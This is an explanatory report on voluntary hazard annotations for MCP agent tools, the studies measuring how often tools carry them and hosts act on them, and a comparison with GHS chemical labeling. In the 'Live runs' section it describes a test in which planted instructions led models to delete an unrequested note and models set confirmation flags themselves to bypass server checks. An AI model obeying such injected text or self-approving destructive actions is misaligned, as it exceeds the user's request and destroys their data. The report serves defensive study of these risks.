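# Mandatory Hazard Labels for the Tools That AI Agents Use

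## What is a hazard label on an AI agent's tool?

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task by calling tools, often over many steps. A tool is a function that a program offers to the agent, such as searching a mailbox, deleting files, or moving money. A hazard label on a tool is a short, standardized statement of the harm the tool can do, placed where a person or software will read it before the agent acts. The law requires such labels on drums of solvent and boxes of medicine. Labels on agent tools are much newer, and a tool's author is free to omit them.

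The main example comes from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which many agents find and call tools. In MCP, a server is a program that offers tools, and a host is the application that runs the model. The host forwards the model's tool calls to the server and may ask the user first. The specification often uses the term "client" for the part of the host that talks to a server, but the difference does not matter here. A registry is a public catalogue where authors list their servers for others to find. MCP has an official registry, with publishing guides and a moderation policy.

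### A mail server with three tools

Suppose a small company writes an MCP server for mail with three tools: search_mail, send_mail and delete_mail. A user installs the server in a host, such as a desktop chat application, and asks the application to clear out last month's newsletters.

The host first asks the server for its list of tools, and the server returns three definitions. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification page on this exchange, says that a definition contains a name, a description in ordinary language, a schema of the arguments the tool accepts, and optional annotations, which are machine-readable fields that describe how the tool behaves. The host presents the tools to the model. The model picks search_mail and fills in the arguments, the host sends the call, and the server returns the matching messages. The model reads them, picks out the newsletters and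 calls delete_mail with their identifiers.

The host can ask the user for approval before each call. The specification says that a human SHOULD always be able to refuse a call. In technical standards, SHOULD marks a recommendation and MUST marks a requirement, so each host decides for itself when to ask. Asking about every search would annoy users, but never asking would sooner or later lead to a mistake such as deleting the wrong mail. To ask only when it matters, the host needs information about what each tool can do, and a label is one source of it.

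### Hazard, risk and barriers

Hazard is the harm something can cause, regardless of circumstances. Risk is how likely and how severe that harm is in a given use. The hazard of delete_mail is always that it destroys messages, but its risk is close to nil in a test account of dummy mail and considerable in a law firm's only mailbox with no backup. The author of the mail server knows what the tool does but not whose mailbox it will be used on, so a label distributed with the tool can describe its hazard but very little of its risk. Risk also depends on which other tools the agent has, because tools that are harmless on their own can be dangerous in combination.

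A hazard label describes a tool but doesn't restrict its use, whereas a permission limits what a caller may do regardless of the tool's label. *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) quotes Microsoft's advice against granting "full mailbox access where read-only would do". If the user gives the mail server a read-only credential, delete_mail fails even when the model calls it and the host allows the call. The specification also lets a server list only the tools that the caller's credential covers, in which case the model never sees delete_mail.

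A sandbox is another barrier, an enclosure that limits what a program can reach. Hosts already use a sandboxed frame to display the interactive screens that some servers supply, according to the announcement of the standard's July 2026 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026). In a March 2026 post on tool annotations, Model Context Protocol's maintainers wrote that anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool cannot leak data should use network controls or a sandbox, not a true-or-false hint.

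### The five annotation fields

MCP has five annotation fields, and all of them are optional. Four have names ending in "Hint".

The title is the name shown to people, such as "Delete mail" for delete_mail. It affects safety only if it is misleading.

A tool's developer sets readOnlyHint to true to state that the tool does not change its environment. The Model Context Protocol reference page *Class ToolAnnotations* explains that a read-only tool does not create, update or delete data in any system. A host can use the field to skip the confirmation dialog, for example when an agent searches mail.

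The destructiveHint field matters only for tools that change something. It is true for tools that may delete or overwrite data and false for tools that only add data. When it is true, a host can show a warning that lists what is about to be lost.

An idempotent operation has the same effect done twice as done once. By setting idempotentHint to true, a tool's author states that repeating a call with the same arguments changes nothing further, so a host can safely retry after a failure. If the connection drops just after the host sends a call to send_mail, the host cannot know whether the message went out, and a retry may send it again. Deleting message number 4,117 a second time does no harm, but repeating a call to delete "the newest message" would delete a different message, so the right value depends on how the author designed the tool. The field became somewhat more important with the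 protocol's July 2026 revision. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) reports that the revision removed the mechanism for resuming a broken response over the web, so a host that still wants the result now has to send the request again.

A tool's author sets openWorldHint to true to state that the tool deals with an open-ended set of outside parties. Web search is the standard example, and an agent's private memory store is the standard counterexample. The other hints help a host decide what to do before a call. This one also helps after the call, when the host can examine the tool's output with more suspicion because outside material can carry a prompt injection, which is planted text that makes an agent follow an attacker's instructions.

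When a field is missing, the host should assume the worst. An unlabeled tool counts as one that changes things, may destroy them, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world. Here are the three mail tools, filled in by a conscientious author:

| Field | Assumed if missing | search_mail | send_mail | delete_mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| title | none | Search mail | Send mail | Delete mail |
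| readOnlyHint | false | true | false | false |
| destructiveHint | true | not relevant | false | true |
| idempotentHint | false | not relevant | false | true |
| openWorldHint | true | true | true | false |

Most of these values are easy to set. The worked examples in the developer documentation for Nuxt, a framework for building websites, label a tool that creates a record as not destructive and not safe to repeat, and a tool that deletes a record as destructive but safe to repeat.

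Two of the values are hard to choose. One is the "false" for send_mail under destructiveHint. In ordinary speech, a destructive tool is one that can do something hard to undo, and a sent message is hard to undo. But MCP's field contrasts "destructive" with "additive", and sending a message adds one. The "false" follows that definition, so a host that warns only about destructive tools will let the agent email the whole client list without warning the user.

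The other is the "true" for search_mail under openWorldHint. A mailbox is a closed store, like a memory, so an author could write "false" in good faith, but it also contains messages from strangers. The maintainers concede that "external" might mean anything outside the company network or anything beyond the local machine, and they advise hosts to treat whatever counts as external for a tool as a possible source of untrusted content. That advice helps only if the author considered the mail external.

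### What use is a hint that nobody can trust?

The annotations entered the protocol with its revision of 26 March 2025. By Dhamsania's chronology, MCP had launched in November 2024 with no authorization rules, and the March revision also added the first ones. All three later revisions, in June 2025, November 2025 and July 2026, reworked the authorization rules. The maintainers have kept the annotations few, and they say that this was deliberate. For instance, when somebody proposed a taskHint, it went into a separate part of the tool definition because it described how a tool runs, not what it does.

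The restraint stems from an argument during the original review. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, agreed that the information would be very useful if it were reliable, but wondered what a host should do with a flag known to be "not trustable". Another participant, Basil Hosmer, argued that hosts should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the title.

Suppose the mail server's author is dishonest and sets `readOnlyHint: true` on `delete_mail`. A host that relies on the label skips the confirmation step, and the user loses their mail. Without a label, the host would have applied the cautious default and asked the user to confirm. A false label is therefore worse than a missing one, which is a good reason to hesitate before labeling tools widely.

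The review ended in a three-part compromise. All the fields are "hints" and are not guaranteed to describe the tool faithfully. Hosts MUST treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Each host decides how much weight to give a hint, based on what it knows about the server. The MUST rule still stands in the July 2026 specification.

The exception for "trusted" servers weakens the rule. The protocol lets each host decide which servers qualify, and the maintainers report that most hosts trust any server that has been installed. Agents can call tools only from installed servers, so under that interpretation the exception covers almost every case.

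The rule is also broader than it needs to be. Under the programmers' reference, hosts should never base decisions about using a tool on annotations from untrusted servers, whether those annotations describe the tool as safe or dangerous. Only the reassuring values need trust. Because the defaults assume the worst, a truthful annotation can only give the host a reason to be less cautious. A host risks little by believing an untrusted server that labels a tool destructive, since an attacker gains almost nothing from that label.

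### Proposals for richer fields

Anyone can propose a change to MCP by writing a Specification Enhancement Proposal. By March 2026, five open proposals dealt with new annotations or something close to them. The most developed was a draft on trust and sensitivity from GitHub and OpenAI, which had run into gaps while operating MCP servers and hosts in production. A second draft proposed a comprehensive set of annotations for governance and the user interface. The other three were at an earlier stage, and each proposed a single field: secretHint for secrets, unsafeOutputHint for tools whose output may be unsafe, and trustedHint.

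The maintainers describe two groups with different needs. Developers of autonomous agents find confirmation dialogs disruptive and rely on sandboxes, so they barely notice annotations. Companies that deploy agents in their own offices want a much richer set of annotations. Tool authors who don't want to wait for new annotations can already add private fields under names they choose, but off-the-shelf hosts won't read fields their makers don't know about, so any field meant to work everywhere has to go through the standard.

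The maintainers judge a new field by whether a host would behave differently after reading it. One maintainer, Jonathan Hefner, objected to an early draft of the governance proposal because it was not clear to him how a host's behavior would change. The maintainers also ask whether a field is a hint or a contract. They argue that a field whose usefulness depends on its being true belongs in the authorization layer or the runtime, not in the annotations.

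In April 2026 the project set up an interest group to sort out the proposals. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* lists facilitators from GitHub and OpenAI and puts four draft proposals on the agenda: the trust and sensitivity fields, the comprehensive set, a mechanism for checking a call before making it, and a way to state model preferences for tools. The three single-field proposals are not on the agenda, though the charter describes the list as incomplete. The group can recommend changes but not make them.

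No change to the tool hints has been adopted since. The July 2026 revision was the largest since launch, but its list of changes includes none to the hints. Model Context Protocol's *v2026_07_28*, a set of programming types generated from that revision, has the same five fields with the same defaults. On 28 November 2026, Model Context Protocol's list of accepted and final proposals included none of the annotation proposals.

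The next revision also looks unlikely to add richer hazard hints. In August, Model Context Protocol announced five priority areas and warned that maintainers would review work in those areas first. The roadmap that Model Context Protocol (2026) updated on 16 November has an item headed "primitive annotations", but its deliverables do not include richer hazard hints. The item concerns notes on the audience and priority of content. Few developers have adopted these notes, and the maintainers may drop them.

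Under the schedule that Model Context Protocol published on 11 November, the next revision is due on 30 March 2027, and proposals for it must be final by mid-January. A proposal needs a sponsor before then. Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines* direct an interest group to start a working group for this purpose. A proposal that misses January will have to wait for the September 2027 release unless it is added late, which is possible because the roadmap is not binding.

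### Labels in the browser

WebMCP, a related standard that has moved faster, lets a web page offer tools to an AI agent in the visitor's browser. The Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP*, a draft with editors from Microsoft and Google, compares such a page to an MCP server whose tools run in the page's own code.

Chrome for Developers (2026), Google's documentation site for web programmers, recommends three hints in security guidance last updated on 1 September 2026. The first is the familiar readOnlyHint. The second, untrustedContentHint, marks tools that return user-written or outside material. The third, consequentialHint, marks tools that take high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as booking travel or transferring money, so that the agent or browser can ask the user to confirm.

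The two new hints fit the two awkward cells in the mail table. If the mail company offered its tools through a web page, it would put untrustedContentHint on search_mail, without having to decide whether a mailbox is an "open world". It would put consequentialHint on send_mail, without having to decide whether sending an email adds or destroys something. The new hints are an improvement as vocabulary.

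It places no stronger obligation on authors than MCP does. The guidance is labeled preliminary, and it advises authors to add the hints but does not require them to. The draft is a community report, not a standard of the World Wide Web Consortium, the web's main standards body. In October 2026, Chrome for Developers (2026) was still inviting developers to join an "origin trial", an experiment open to sites that sign up, which began with Chrome 149.

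### What "mandatory" would add

A mandatory label would differ from these hints in four ways. First, every tool would have to carry one. This part is technically easy because MCP already has a similar rule. When a tool definition contains a malformed instruction for copying arguments into web headers, a host that connects over the web MUST drop that tool from the list. The standard could treat a missing hazard label the same way, so delete_mail would not reach the model until its author had filled in the fields.

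But a rule of that kind detects only blank and malformed entries. Tool authors would need common criteria for what the entries mean, so that two honest authors would label send_mail the same way. At present, one could call it harmless because it only adds something, and another could call it destructive because nobody can take back a sent message.

Someone other than the tool's author would have to check the label against the tool's behavior, before or after publication. MCP's exchange of tool definitions includes no such check, so the host receives the annotation as the author wrote it.

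The last element is a penalty. Under the current rules, an author who marks delete_mail as read-only risks little more than that a host will stop trusting the server, and by then the mail has been deleted. The penalty could be removal from a registry, a block by the large hosts or a fine. Any of these would turn the annotation from a hint into what the maintainers call a contract, which they have said it should not be.

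## How well does voluntary labeling of agent tools work today?

Voluntary labeling works only if server authors fill in the hints truthfully and the makers of host applications design them to act on those hints. Four studies published between July and November 2026 measure one or both of these conditions. Excluding one very large publisher, roughly half of the tools they examined carry no label. Few hosts do anything with the labels that exist, and most open-source hosts run a tool without asking the user first.

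### How many tools carry a label?

The most direct way to check how well voluntary labeling works is to start a random sample of servers and read the tool definitions they send. Afsar (2026) did this in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, using the official registry, which listed 24,135 servers in August 2026. Afsar drew 400 servers at random from the 7,258 active ones that run on the user's own computer and come from npm, the main catalogue of JavaScript packages, and tried to start each one once, without repairing it or supplying a password. Of the 400, 195 worked, 150 failed to start, 53 needed credentials, and two had unavailable packages.

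The working servers offered 2,766 tools, of which 1,626 (58.8%) had no annotations. No server annotated only some of its tools, as 72 annotated all of them, 122 annotated none, and one offered no tools. Whether a delete tool has a label therefore depends on whether the project uses labels, and hardly at all on how dangerous the tool is. Partly labeled servers probably exist, since Afsar found four in an earlier, unreleased run, but the new sample suggests that they make up at most about 1.5% of servers.

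The sample covers only local npm servers, which made up 30.7% of the registry in August, and their share was falling. It also excludes the 53 servers that needed credentials. Servers that can access someone's mailbox or bank account are likely to need credentials, so the sample may underrepresent the tools for which labels matter most.

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, covered the other part of the registry, the remote servers that run on their publishers' machines. On 27 July 2026 they requested the tool lists of all 9,234 servers without calling any of the tools. About half (4,838) returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291. Of these tools, 74.0% had at least one of the four hints, and 61.7% had all four.

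This looks far better than Afsar's result, but one publisher accounts for most of the difference. It runs 1,274 of the responding servers and offers 44,227 tools (45.0% of the total), all of which have all four hints. Of the remaining tools, 52.8% have at least one hint and 30.3% have all four.

| Study | Tools counted | Share with any annotation |
|---|---|---|
| Afsar | Random draw of local servers | 41.2% |
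| Afsar | Hand-picked reference and popular servers | 58.5% |
| Trofimov and Novikov | All remote servers that answered | 74.0% |
| Trofimov and Novikov | The same, without the largest publisher | 52.8% |

Sampling by popularity also overestimates how common labels are. Afsar ran the same test on 24 well-known servers (second row of the table), and their tools were much more likely to have annotations than those in the random draw. Both studies count by tool, which gives a publisher with 44,227 tools 44,227 times the weight of a publisher with one. The gap of about twelve points between the random draw and the trimmed census could come from the difference between local and remote servers, but neither study tested that.

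*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026), which covers a different collection of servers, counts annotations on 325 of 1,856 tools, or 17.5%. All 1,856 have the three fields that tools are expected to have (name, description and argument schema). Afsar likewise found no fatal errors in the argument schemas of all 2,766 tools. Tool authors, or the programming libraries they use, reliably fill in what the protocol requires but often skip what is optional. This is fairly good evidence that requiring labels would get them onto tools, whether or not the labels were true.

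### Fields that carry no information

A filled-in field can also be useless. In the census, one combination of values (read-only, not destructive, safe to repeat, open-world) covers 39.9% of all tools, but only 7.3% when the largest publisher is excluded. That publisher evidently applies a template, which may well be accurate, for instance if most of its tools only look things up. Trofimov and Novikov don't guess at anyone's intentions. But 44,227 completed forms do not show that anyone considered each tool individually.

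The hint that deals most directly with harm, destructiveHint, is the least informative. Developers set it on 65.8% of the tools in the census, but most of those tools are also marked read-only, which makes the hint meaningless. Only 12.9% of all tools have a destructiveHint that applies to them, and only 3.1% are labeled as destructive. Excluding the largest publisher barely changes these two figures (11.7% and 3.2%).

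The labels that matter to a careful host are the ones that call a tool safe. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) gives some reason to doubt them, because it documents servers whose tool descriptions do not match their code.

### Does anyone ask before a tool does damage?

A label can protect a user only if it leads to action, usually a question to the user. Either the host or the server can ask. The server does this by sending its question back through the host, which MCP calls elicitation. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured both hosts and servers from source code and then combined the results.

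The researchers began with the 17,554 public repositories in the official registry that hold servers in Python, TypeScript or JavaScript and are neither archived nor copies of other repositories. They took the 200 with the most GitHub stars and 800 others at random. A rule-based program searched the code for tools that looked destructive, and the researchers selected 366 of these. Two AI models from different companies independently read each tool's code, and a third model settled their disagreements. The models judged 269 of the tools destructive, meaning that some call could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send a message, move money or run arbitrary commands.

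Yao and colleagues sorted destructive tools into five tiers, according to what happens by default when a model calls them. The table shows how each tier would apply to the delete_mail tool.

| Tier | What the server does when the model calls delete_mail | Estimated share of destructive tools |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Deletes the mail. The tool has no destructive label | 70% |
| T1 | Deletes the mail. The tool has a destructive label | 20% |
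| T2 | Requires a confirmation that the model can supply itself, such as setting "confirm" to true | 8.9% |
| T3 | Asks the user, but deletes the mail anyway if the host cannot pass the question on | 0.2% |
| T4 | Asks the user and refuses to act without an answer | 0.5% |

The study's main estimate for servers is that 90% of destructive tools fall into the first two tiers, which have no server-side confirmation (95% confidence interval 82% to 95%). The split between the two tiers is much less certain, with an interval of 43% to 88% for T0 alone.

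When the researchers listed every tool in 40 of the repositories, they found that the search program had missed 83% of the destructive ones. They corrected the estimate for this, and none of the missed tools asked the user anything. Two people also labeled 60 of the tools without seeing the models' answers. They agreed with the models on the tier for 58 tools but disagreed in five cases on whether a tool was destructive. Each time, the models had called an action destructive that the people considered reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project. The researchers estimate that the models overcount destructive tools by roughly 12%.

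The 40 repositories contained 1,519 tools, of which 319 (21%) were destructive. In the census, tool authors labeled 3.1% of tools as destructive. The two samples differ, and Yao and colleagues count sending a message as destructive, though MCP's definition does not. Even so, the sevenfold gap makes it likely that many destructive tools lack the label.

The researchers found only 168 tools, in 19 of the 1,000 repositories, that by default ask the user through elicitation before a destructive action. If the host cannot pass the question on, 130 of them can still run without a person's answer: 100 accept a confirmation from the model instead, and 30 go ahead without one. Some developers deliberately leave confirmation to the host. The developer of a server for QGIS, a mapping program, turned off the server's own confirmation by default, reasoning that hosts already guard destructive calls.

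### What hosts do with the labels

Yao and colleagues examined how 41 popular open-source hosts handle an ordinary tool call in a fresh installation. The hosts were 25 applications and 16 software development kits (SDKs), which are libraries that programmers use to build their own agents. By default, 32 of the 41 have no approval step. These are all 16 SDKs and 16 of the applications, including Cline, Goose and LibreChat. Seven other hosts ask before ordinary calls. In Qwen Code, an AI model decides, and OpenAI's Codex CLI uses the tool's annotations to decide.

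Apart from Qwen Code and Codex CLI, no host behaved differently when a tool was labeled destructive. The hosts that ask the user for approval would have asked anyway, and the others ignored the label. Labels that mark a tool as safe have slightly more effect, since VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, skips the approval question for tools marked read-only.

OpenAI uses the hints more than most, and they affect which tool calls need approval. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode*, ChatGPT in that mode assumes that any tool without a read-only hint can change things, and by default it asks for confirmation before calling one. Codex handles contradictory labels sensibly. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it always requires approval for a tool with a destructive annotation, even if the tool also has a read-only one.

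Users rarely see these labels. Model Context Protocol (2026) reported in March that no host showed the labels in its approval prompts or let users filter tools by them. The closest feature in production was a read-only mode in GitHub's server, which about 17% of the server's users had turned on.

### Combining the two sides

A destructive call is unguarded only if neither the server nor the host requires approval. Yao and colleagues therefore paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each host and worked out whether a person would have to approve the call under default settings. With the 25 applications, 60.7% of the pairs run with no enforced approval. With all 41 hosts, the share is 74.9%. Servers require approval so rarely that the outcome depends almost entirely on the host, and these shares mostly reflect how many hosts on the list have no approval step.

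The result therefore depends heavily on which hosts are counted. When the researchers added seven closed-source applications, among them Claude Code, Claude Desktop and Cursor, the share for applications fell from 60.7% to 47.5%. The share for the seven new ones must be close to zero to lower an average over 32 applications that much. If the documentation is right, people who use one of those products with its default settings are much better protected than the headline figure suggests, but the researchers had no source code to check it against. The figures also give a little-used project the same weight as a product with millions of users, and they leave out what users do later, such as clicking "always allow".

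A larger but rougher survey, *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It searched GitHub for open-source applications that call MCP tools, excluded those with fewer than ten stars, and used an AI model to classify the remaining 1,723. Of these, 37.2% had an approval step that makes the tool wait for the user's answer. In 77.2%, the user could turn servers or tools on and off in advance, but the model could then call any enabled tool freely. The remaining 20.0% had neither control.

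The classifications seem reliable, matching the researchers' own in 98.3% of cases on 50 applications and 96.5% on a further 30. The survey's weakness is that it records whether an approval step exists somewhere in the code, not whether it is on by default. For example, Majeed and colleagues describe the desktop application 5ire as asking before each call, whereas Yao and colleagues list it as having no approval step by default. The code may have changed between the two studies, or users may have to turn the step on. If the latter is common, 37.2% is too high.

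Unguarded calls matter more as agents take on more consequential work. Majeed and colleagues cite Stein's analysis of 177,436 tools, in which tools that act directly on the outside world rose from 27% to 65% of tool use between November 2024 and February 2026.

### Live runs

Yao and colleagues also ran some of the hosts against a small test server that stored notes and offered a tool to delete them. They asked each agent to delete one old note. In one version of the server, the delete tool had only an annotation. The coding agent OpenCode and four SDKs deleted the note without asking anyone. In another version, the tool required a confirmation flag, and the models set the flag themselves. Codex CLI and the coding agent Crush showed the user a dialog first, and cancelling it stopped the deletion.

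In a second experiment, the list of notes also contained a prompt injection, an instruction to delete a note the user had not mentioned. The researchers tested five inexpensive models through the four SDKs. One model never deleted the extra note. The other four did so in 479 of 960 runs. On the server with only an annotation, all 180 attempted deletions went through. The confirmation flag stopped some attempts when the planted text didn't mention it, but 127 of 169 still succeeded.

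The result is weak evidence of how often such attacks succeed in general, because the models were cheap ones and their behavior ranged from 8 attempts in 80 runs to 80 in 80. It does show that when the host ignored the label, the label never stopped a model that had decided to delete the note.

### What if every host took the labels seriously?

The protocol already tells hosts to assume that unlabeled tools may be destructive. Yao and colleagues calculated what would happen if every host followed this rule and asked the user about any tool whose author had not marked it read-only or non-destructive, and they compared this with two other changes. In the table, "harmless" tools are those that the search program flagged as possibly destructive and the AI models then judged not to be. All figures are percentages of pairs with the 25 applications.

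| Default behavior | Destructive tools that run unapproved | Destructive tools that the server refuses to run | Harmless tools that trigger a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 60.7 | 0.7 | 32.5 |
| Every host passes on servers' questions | 56.7 | 0.0 | 35.2 |
| Every host asks unless the label says safe | 5.4 | 0.7 | 82.6 |
| Every destructive tool refuses to run unless the user has answered the server's question | 0.0 | 71.0 | 32.5 |

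Having hosts relay servers' questions helps little because so few servers send any. Making every tool refuse to run without an answer is completely safe but nearly useless, because most hosts cannot relay the question and most destructive calls would fail. Of the three options, only changing the hosts' default removes most of the danger and still lets the tools work. It cuts unapproved pairs from 60.7% to 5.4% without new labels.

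But the share of harmless tools that trigger a question to the user rises from 32.5% to 82.6%, because their authors have not labeled them safe and the host cannot distinguish them from dangerous ones. If the mail server's author leaves out all annotations, the host asks before every search, every message sent and every deletion. An honest read-only label on search_mail removes the questions about searches without reducing the user's protection. A false read-only label on delete_mail removes the questions about deletions too, and the server is unlikely to ask instead.

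The remaining 5.4% are pairs in which a destructive tool is labeled read-only or non-destructive and the server does not confirm the call. Some of these labels may be neither lies nor mistakes, because send_mail is non-destructive by MCP's definition but destructive by Yao and colleagues' definition. The researchers point out that hosts could skip the question only for read-only tools, which would catch cases like send_mail but produce even more questions.

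Requiring a label on every tool could therefore spare users many unnecessary approval prompts, but it could also lead to more false "safe" labels if authors who now leave the field empty chose whatever value stopped the prompts.

The 5.4% figure covers only tools that the search program flagged. Including the destructive tools it missed raises the share across all 41 hosts to 10.6%, which is a minimum because the researchers assumed that tools the program never found had no labels. The 82.6% figure applies to harmless tools that look dangerous, so it is a poor guide to tools in general. For those, the census gives a rough minimum of 47.2%, the share of remote tools outside the largest publisher that have no annotation at all. A host with the new default would ask about every one of them.

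Neither figure shows how many approval requests a person would face in a day, because the study counts tools, not calls. If an agent searches a mailbox forty times for each message it deletes, a missing label on search_mail would cause most of the interruptions. People may also approve requests without thinking. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 participants explicitly approved most of the agent actions that went too far.

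## How do chemical hazard labels work, and how often are they wrong?

Hazard labels on chemicals are compulsory, but producers usually write them. They show what a legal requirement can achieve when sellers label their own products. The requirement gets labels onto products but does not ensure that they are correct. In 2018, inspectors in 28 European countries checked the labels of more than 3,000 hazardous products and found faults in a third of them.

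### From test data to label

These labels follow the Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS), a set of common rules that the United Nations maintains. Before the GHS, a chemical could count as flammable in one country but not in another, so exporters had to prepare different labels for the same product. Governments called for a common system at a UN conference in 1992, and the first edition appeared in 2003. The UN revises it every two years. The tenth edition is *Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS)* (2023). The eleventh came out in September 2025, according to a notice from the consultancy CIRS Group, *Breaking! The 11th Revised Edition of the UN GHS Officially Released*.

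The GHS has legal force only where a government writes it into its own legislation, and each government decides which parts to adopt. The UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC, 2025) counts more than 70 countries that have adopted the system or are working to adopt it.

A company that makes a cleaning fluid gathers and reviews the existing data on the fluid and its ingredients, then compares them with the GHS criteria to find its hazard class and category. The class is the kind of hazard, such as flammable liquids, skin corrosion or acute toxicity. The category is how severe the hazard is, and Category 1 is the most severe. The tenth edition of the GHS has 17 chapters on physical hazards, ten on health hazards and two on environmental hazards.

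The GHS prescribes the main parts of the label for each hazard category: a pictogram (a symbol in a diamond-shaped frame), a signal word ("Danger" or "Warning") and a hazard statement, a fixed phrase such as "Toxic if swallowed". Some mild categories have no pictogram. The supplier cannot change these parts. It has more freedom with precautionary statements, which tell the user what to do, such as "Keep out of reach of children", because the UN has not fully standardized them. It may also add other information, as long as this does not contradict the standard parts or cast doubt on them.

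Suppliers also give professional customers a safety data sheet, a 16-section document that covers the chemical's classification, hazardous ingredients, and physical and toxicological data. Workers can consult the sheet and should have been trained to understand the symbols. The United Nations regards this training as an integral part of the system. Consumers usually have only the label. Suppliers may keep the names and concentrations of some ingredients secret, but they must still disclose the hazards. A similar rule could apply to agent tools whose code is private.

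The GHS does not require new tests, so a substance that nobody has tested for a particular hazard can go without a warning about it unless another law, such as a pesticide law, requires the data. Existing data may conflict, and for many hazard classes the supplier needs an expert to weigh animal studies against human experience. A single well-conducted positive study may justify a classification.

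Chemical hazard labels are based on hazard rather than risk, which the UN sums up as hazard times exposure. Regulators can base some consumer product labels on the likelihood of injury instead. The labeling rules don't cover medicines at the point where a patient takes them, because the dose is known and a drug regulator has already judged the risk acceptable.

### A worked example: a poison, diluted

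Acute oral toxicity, or poisoning from a single or short-term exposure by mouth, is a good example because its hazard categories depend on a number, the acute toxicity estimate (ATE), in milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Where possible, the ATE is the LD50, the dose that kills half of the test animals, usually rats. A lower ATE means a stronger poison.

| Category | ATE by mouth (mg/kg) | Pictogram | Signal word | Hazard statement |
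|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 or less | Skull and crossbones | Danger | Fatal if swallowed |
| 2 | Over 5, up to 50 | Skull and crossbones | Danger | Fatal if swallowed |
| 3 | Over 50, up to 300 | Skull and crossbones | Danger | Toxic if swallowed |
| 4 | Over 300, up to 2,000 | Exclamation mark | Warning | Harmful if swallowed |
| 5 | Over 2,000, up to 5,000 | None | Warning | May be harmful if swallowed |

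The cut-offs have been stable. The United Nations' *Health Hazards* (2009), from the third edition, lists the same cut-offs. EU law also uses them but stops at category 4, as REACH Online's *Criteria for classification of substances as acutely toxic* shows.

Take an ingredient with an ATE of 100 mg/kg. On its own it falls in category 3, so its label carries the skull and crossbones and the word "Danger". Now the company dissolves it in water, so that it makes up 20% of a cleaning fluid. If somebody has tested the fluid itself, the company must use that result. If not, it looks for test data on a sufficiently similar mixture. Only when it has neither does it calculate the toxicity from the ingredients:

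100 / ATEmix = sum of (Ci / ATEi)

Here Ci is the percentage of each ingredient and ATEi is that ingredient's estimate. An animal that swallows some of the mixture takes in a fraction of a lethal dose of each ingredient. The formula assumes that these fractions can be added together, and that the mixture reaches its lethal dose when their sum is one.

The company can leave out the water, since the rules let it ignore ingredients presumed not to be acutely toxic. The right-hand side is 20/100, or 0.2, so ATEmix is 100/0.2, or 500 mg/kg. The fluid falls in category 4, so its label has an exclamation mark, the word "Warning" and the statement "Harmful if swallowed".

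The same calculation gives the concentrations at which the label changes. At one-third strength, ATEmix is 300 mg/kg and the label needs the skull again. Below 5%, ATEmix rises above 2,000 mg/kg, and an EU label no longer needs a swallowing warning on that basis. A company can get a milder label by reformulating the product, which also makes it safer.

The company could also leave ingredients untested. This works up to a point, because the formula in effect counts ingredients of unknown toxicity as harmless if they make up no more than 10% of the mixture. Above 10%, the company has to replace the 100 on the left of the formula with 100 minus the unknown percentage, which amounts to assuming that the unknown part is as toxic as the rest. Suppose untested ingredients make up 45% of the fluid, the poison still makes up 20%, and water makes up the rest. Then ATEmix is 55/0.2, or 275 mg/kg, and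 the fluid is back in category 3. The company must also state what percentage of the mixture has unknown toxicity if any untested ingredient that it cannot otherwise assess is present at 1% or more. MCP treats missing information more harshly, because its defaults assume the worst when a field is left out.

Two careful suppliers can both follow the rules and still label the same mixture differently. When a supplier knows an ingredient's category but not its ATE, the GHS provides a deliberately cautious substitute value, which is 100 mg/kg for category 3. Suppose a mixture contains 35% of a category 3 ingredient whose true ATE is 290 mg/kg. A supplier who knows only the category calculates 286 mg/kg for the mixture and labels it "Danger". A supplier with the test result calculates 829 mg/kg and labels it "Warning". Unlike a disagreement over send_mail, which comes from the criteria, this one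 comes from the data, and a third person with both files could quickly explain it.

### Who decides the class?

The UN designed the GHS so that suppliers could classify their own products as far as possible, partly because there are too many chemicals for any authority to regulate one by one. The EU put the system into law through its Classification, Labelling and Packaging (CLP) Regulation. A company must classify, label and package a hazardous substance or mixture before placing it on the EU market.

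A company that does not change a mixture's composition may use the hazard class that another company in the supply chain has worked out. In the 2018 inspections, companies had classified only about half of the mixtures themselves. This saves a lot of duplicated work, but one manufacturer's mistake can end up on the labels of everyone who resells the product.

For some substances, EU authorities set the hazard class, and suppliers have to use it. These harmonized classifications are listed in an annex to CLP. According to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) press release *44 % of hazardous mixtures not compliant with classification and labelling obligations* (2019), they concentrate on the most serious hazards: cancer, genetic mutations, harm to reproduction and allergic reactions of the airways. A supplier who mixes such a substance into a product still has to work out the product's class.

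ECHA also keeps an inventory of the hazard classes that suppliers report to it, and suppliers can report different classes for the same substance. In 2018, the inspectors compared the substances named in safety data sheets with this inventory and found that 92% matched a report. Matching any one report seems to have been enough, so the figure does not show how often suppliers disagree.

In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces the Hazard Communication Standard. OSHA's *International Programs* page records that the 2012 version followed the third edition of the GHS. In May 2024 OSHA updated the standard, mainly to match the seventh edition, and gave companies several years to comply. The standard classifies mixtures by the same method as the UN text. OSHA's *Appendix A to §1910.1200* gives priority to test data on the whole mixture, then to data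 on similar mixtures, then to calculation from the ingredients.

The EU's CLP regulation covers consumer products as well as workplaces, whereas the US standard covers only workplaces, and separate American rules apply to household products and pesticides. OSHA has no general list of binding classifications like the EU's, so American suppliers classify almost everything themselves.

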